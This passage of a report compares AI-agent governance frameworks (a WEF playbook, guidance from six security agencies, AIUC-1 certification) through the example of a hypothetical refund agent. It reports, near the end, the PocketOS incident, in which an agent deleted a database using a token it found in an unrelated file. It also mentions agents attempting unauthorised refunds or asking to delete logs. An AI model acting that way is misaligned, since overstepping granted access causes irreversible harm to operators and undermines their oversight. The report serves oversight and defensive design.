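The second gate comes before live operation. Engineers must show that the controls work in the production system and that staff can pause the agent, revoke its access and return its work to people. The tests must cover missing information, tool failures and attacks. If staff take longer to stop payments in a drill than the two hours in the shop's profile, the shop fails the gate and must fix the problem before launching.

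The third gate applies for as long as the agent runs. The shop must investigate incidents, record every material change as a new version of the profile, and hold its scheduled reviews. Raising a limit requires new test results and new signatures. When the shop retires the agent, it must cancel the agent's credentials and assign its tasks to someone else.

The playbook calls for immediate containment after certain warning signs, such as an agent collecting unusual amounts of data or credentials. But it doesn't state whether a live agent may keep running after a missed review or while it waits for reauthorisation. The shop could settle this by storing the approval's expiry date in the payment service, which would refuse automatic refunds after that date.

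Some of the completion tests also need interpretation. Read literally, the test for Section D would rule out refunds, because it requires consequential events to be reversible and the shop can't recall money it has sent. The Forum probably meant the rule given elsewhere in the playbook, which calls for reversibility only where possible and sets stricter limits on irreversible actions.

The main text and the summary table also disagree about when the Section E design is complete. In the main text, it is complete once the operator has chosen a risk tier, minimum oversight, initial limits and a level of assurance. The table also requires named tests, success criteria and thresholds. The shop should follow the table, because it is too easy to choose a lenient pass mark after seeing the results.

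The Forum's rules also allow a checkpoint to be ordinary code, so staff don't have to approve all 2,000 of the refund agent's requests a day. No critical limit may depend only on another AI system checking the agent. If the shop later let the refund agent call a second agent, the second agent could use only the permissions that both agents held.

### What the six agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners issued more cautious guidance in May 2026. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they say operators should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

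The deployment section starts with threat modelling, which means working out who might attack the system and how. The operator should then decide who is legally accountable, increase the agent's access and independence in phases, and isolate it from other systems. In particular, the agent shouldn't be able to write to its own logs.

Once an agent is in operation, the agencies recommend monitoring its internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. They also want operators to test regularly whether the agent can get around its safeguards. If the agent asks to delete a log, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it.

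An appendix lists prerequisites for any organisation that wants to introduce an agent. Most are ordinary security measures:

- strong authentication, and no more access than each role needs
- credentials that expire when a job is finished
- checks that messages are intact and recent
- checks on suppliers' components
- a regularly tested plan for responding to incidents.

A shop that can't do these things for its existing website isn't ready to add an agent. The agencies also advise organisations to include only components that their owner fully understands. This prerequisite is hard for anyone to meet, because nobody fully understands a language model, and the agencies describe agents' decision-making as opaque in the same guidance. The shop can at best understand exactly what the surrounding code allows the model to do.

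The four main sections, which run from design to operation, contain more than 100 unranked recommendations, so the shop can't tell from the guidance when it has done enough. Some recommendations are also weaker than others. The agencies suggest having several agents agree on moderate-risk actions, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. For a refund, code that checks the order would be better than agreement among agents, since several models can make the same mistake.

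### A ceiling on risk or gradual expansion

The World Economic Forum and the agencies both recommend starting small. The Forum suggests limiting early uses to those where errors have minor consequences and the operator can reverse them. The agencies also support giving an agent more independence as evidence accumulates, so the two groups differ only partly.

The Forum and the agencies differ on how far an agent's authority should expand. The Forum would let an agent take more consequential actions if its results justify it. The agencies would let an agent work more independently, but they advise against using one at all for high-risk or sensitive tasks. Suppose the refund agent makes no serious mistakes for a year and the shop wants to let it approve $2,000 refunds. The Forum would ask for new evidence and signatures. The agencies would also have the shop consider whether approving a $2,000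 refund is still a low-risk task, regardless of the agent's record.

The agencies aren't entirely consistent, because they also describe controls for high-impact actions, such as prior human approval. Their advice makes most sense as a limit on what an agent does without a person's consent. That limit is sensible for harms that are both irreversible and too rare to measure, since even a long record without such harms is weak evidence about them. The Forum's approach is reasonable where ordinary code caps the loss, as the shop's hourly limit does.

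Whether the refund agent counts as non-sensitive depends on what it can read. Customers' addresses are sensitive, but the model doesn't need them to handle most complaints. The shop could give it only the price, delivery date and order status.

### What AIUC-1 checks

AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent as its operator has configured it, including its tools and permissions. Under D003, the requirement on tool calls, the operator should restrict the agent to approved functions, validate arguments before a call runs, limit the rate and size of transactions, and log every call. Human approval for sensitive calls is optional. The shop's payment service would meet most of these requirements.

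The logging requirement, E015, covers inputs, processing steps and outputs, along with how the operator stores and protects them. The details an investigator would most want are optional, including the arguments and results of tool calls, human approvals, and protection against tampering. A log could therefore meet the requirement without containing the payment company's refund number.

The evidence for E015 can also be weak. According to a copy of an earlier version on myctrl.tools, an annual check might rely on a screenshot of the logging code or settings, which shows that somebody set up a log but not that the log is complete.

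Requirement D004 calls for outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. They look for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope. This would cover an attempt to get a refund on someone else's order, but the requirement doesn't mention lost confirmations or duplicate payments. At 2,000 requests a day, the agent would handle about 180,000 requests between tests, and its prompt could change in that time.

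Several organisations share the work of certification. Schellman, an audit firm, collects evidence about an operator's controls. BSI, another certification body, offers the same audit. AIUC runs the technical tests, which Schellman describes as thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate.

### How much the certificate is worth

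Independent testers may try attacks that the shop's developers never considered, and they have less reason to overlook a failure just before launch. Their testing is more useful to a shop that buys a finished agent from a supplier, since the shop probably can't inspect the supplier's code.

AIUC has a stake in the scheme's commercial success. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance calls AIUC-1 an independent standard, but that description fits the outside auditors better than it fits AIUC.

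If applicants pay AIUC for certification, it loses income whenever it turns one away, although it would lose much more if buyers stopped trusting its certificates. AIUC would have a stronger reason to be strict if it also insured the agents it certified and had to pay for their failures. Earning only a commission on another company's insurance wouldn't have the same effect.

The standard also has a short record. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has followed earlier certifications, writes that each one takes several cycles to settle and that AIUC-1 is only starting. He notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. AIUC's submission contains no figures on how many agents have passed or failed, so a buyer can't use it to judge how selective the certificate is.

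A shop considering a certified agent should therefore ask for the test report and find out which version AIUC tested, how many attacks it tried, how many succeeded and what the supplier changed afterwards. If the supplier won't share this, the certificate is weak evidence.

### AIUC's advice to financial regulators

In a July 2026 submission, AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, to recommend independent review of high-risk AI uses. Outside assessors would do the review where a firm lacks the expertise or independence to do it itself. AIUC sells this kind of assessment and discloses its commercial interest.

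AIUC is more persuasive when it makes points against that interest. It concedes that a supplier's certificate doesn't show whether a particular customer has configured the system safely, and it warns that relying on a few assessors could give many firms the same false confidence.

The submission includes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. To show that it controls this risk, a firm would collect its tool settings, transaction limits and call records. An outside tester would then attempt forbidden actions. The report would record the pass mark, the failures, the fixes and the retest results. The firm would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The shop could follow the same procedure without buying a certificate.

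The six agencies recommend monitoring a model's written reasoning, while AIUC advises firms to treat it as an unverified explanation and rely on records of actions. AIUC's view fits the earlier experiments on written reasoning better, although AIUC-1 lists reasoning traces as an optional part of a log.

### The main requirements compared

| Requirement | World Economic Forum | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | AIUC-1 |
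|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Enough to reconstruct every consequential event | Prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning and actions | Inputs, steps and outputs; full chains of actions optional |
| Source tracing | Which sources and tools the agent used | What the agent retrieved, and where key parts of its response came from | Citations for factual claims |
| Failure tests | Failed tools, missing information and attacks, before release | Attack exercises and deliberately caused faults | Internal tests before release; outside tests at least every three months |
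| Operator intervention | Tested ability to pause the agent and revoke its access | Live interruption, and human approval for high-impact actions | Failure plans with named owners; controls for users to pause or stop the agent optional |
| Renewal | Scheduled reviews, and reauthorisation after material changes | Continuous evaluation, with no expiry date | Annual audit, and approval of specified changes |

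The three documents are weakest on source tracing. None of them requires the operator to record where each argument in a tool call came from. A citation can show which document a reply refers to, but an agent could cite the returns policy correctly and still take the refund amount from a customer's message.

The logging requirements have a similar gap. The agencies recommend checking agents' reports against independent monitoring systems, but none of the documents specifically requires comparing them with an outside record such as the payment company's list. The shop would have to add both measures itself.

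### Singapore's framework and NIST's work

Singapore's IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have developed a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is separate from IMDA's testing kit. As its title suggests, the framework is a model for organisations to follow, not a law. The World Economic Forum cites it because its expectations depend on the setting in which an agent runs. The setting matters most when agents from several organisations interact and no single party controls their identities, permissions and oversight. This is less relevant to the refund agent, which works inside one shop.

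The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. AIUC cites the version of the initiative's page that NIST updated on 20 April 2026. The initiative is an effort to develop standards, not a standard the shop can comply with, and in May the six agencies still described the relevant standards as immature. The shop should check for newer versions of both before referring to either in a contract.

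### Thresholds left to the operator

These documents set very few numerical pass/fail thresholds for agents. The Forum requires thresholds for each risk tier but lets the operator choose the tiers and thresholds. The agencies ask operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility but don't define how much risk counts as low. AIUC-1 sets how often outsiders must test an agent, but its published requirements don't set a minimum number of attempts or a maximum number of failures.

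Two shops could therefore meet the same requirement with very different risks. A second shop with the same number of refunds per hour and the same detection time might allow $20,000 per refund instead of $200. It would still have a transaction limit, but its maximum loss would be $2 million instead of $20,000.

AIUC-1 gives one performance figure, as an example. It suggests requiring approval for changes that move test performance by 10%, as well as for listed changes such as a new model. A change that reduced the refund agent's success rate from 98% to 89% would fall just short of that figure, but it would raise the number of requests handled wrongly from 40 to 220 a day.

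Leaving most thresholds open is reasonable, because a limit that suits refunds would make no sense for trading or medical records. But the operator then has to set its own thresholds before testing and explain them to whoever approves the release. A certificate or a completed profile is hard to interpret without them.

### Whether compliance reduces incidents

None of the three main documents measures whether operators that comply have fewer incidents. The Forum lists lower operational risk among its intended outcomes. The agencies illustrate their advice with hypothetical scenarios, and AIUC's submission gives no incident rates for certified agents.

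Measuring whether certification reduces incidents would take a large study. If 2% of uncertified agents had a serious incident each year and certification halved that to 1%, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 certified agents and 2,300 similar uncertified ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would also have to account for selection bias, because careful operators are more likely to seek certification and might have had fewer incidents without it.

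An operator can check whether each requirement would have prevented a known incident. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a token it found in an unrelated file. The agencies' prerequisites call for credentials that expire when a job is finished, so the token, which was created for managing web domains, would probably have expired before the agent found it. AIUC-1 calls for restricting agents to approved services, which would have stopped the deletion only if Railway's API wasn't on the list.

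The Forum's profile would have required PocketOS to mark database deletion as permitted, conditional or prohibited, and to enforce that decision with a technical control rather than just an instruction in the prompt. But Crane, the company's founder, wrote that he had no warning of how much the token could do, so PocketOS might have completed the profile without listing database deletion.
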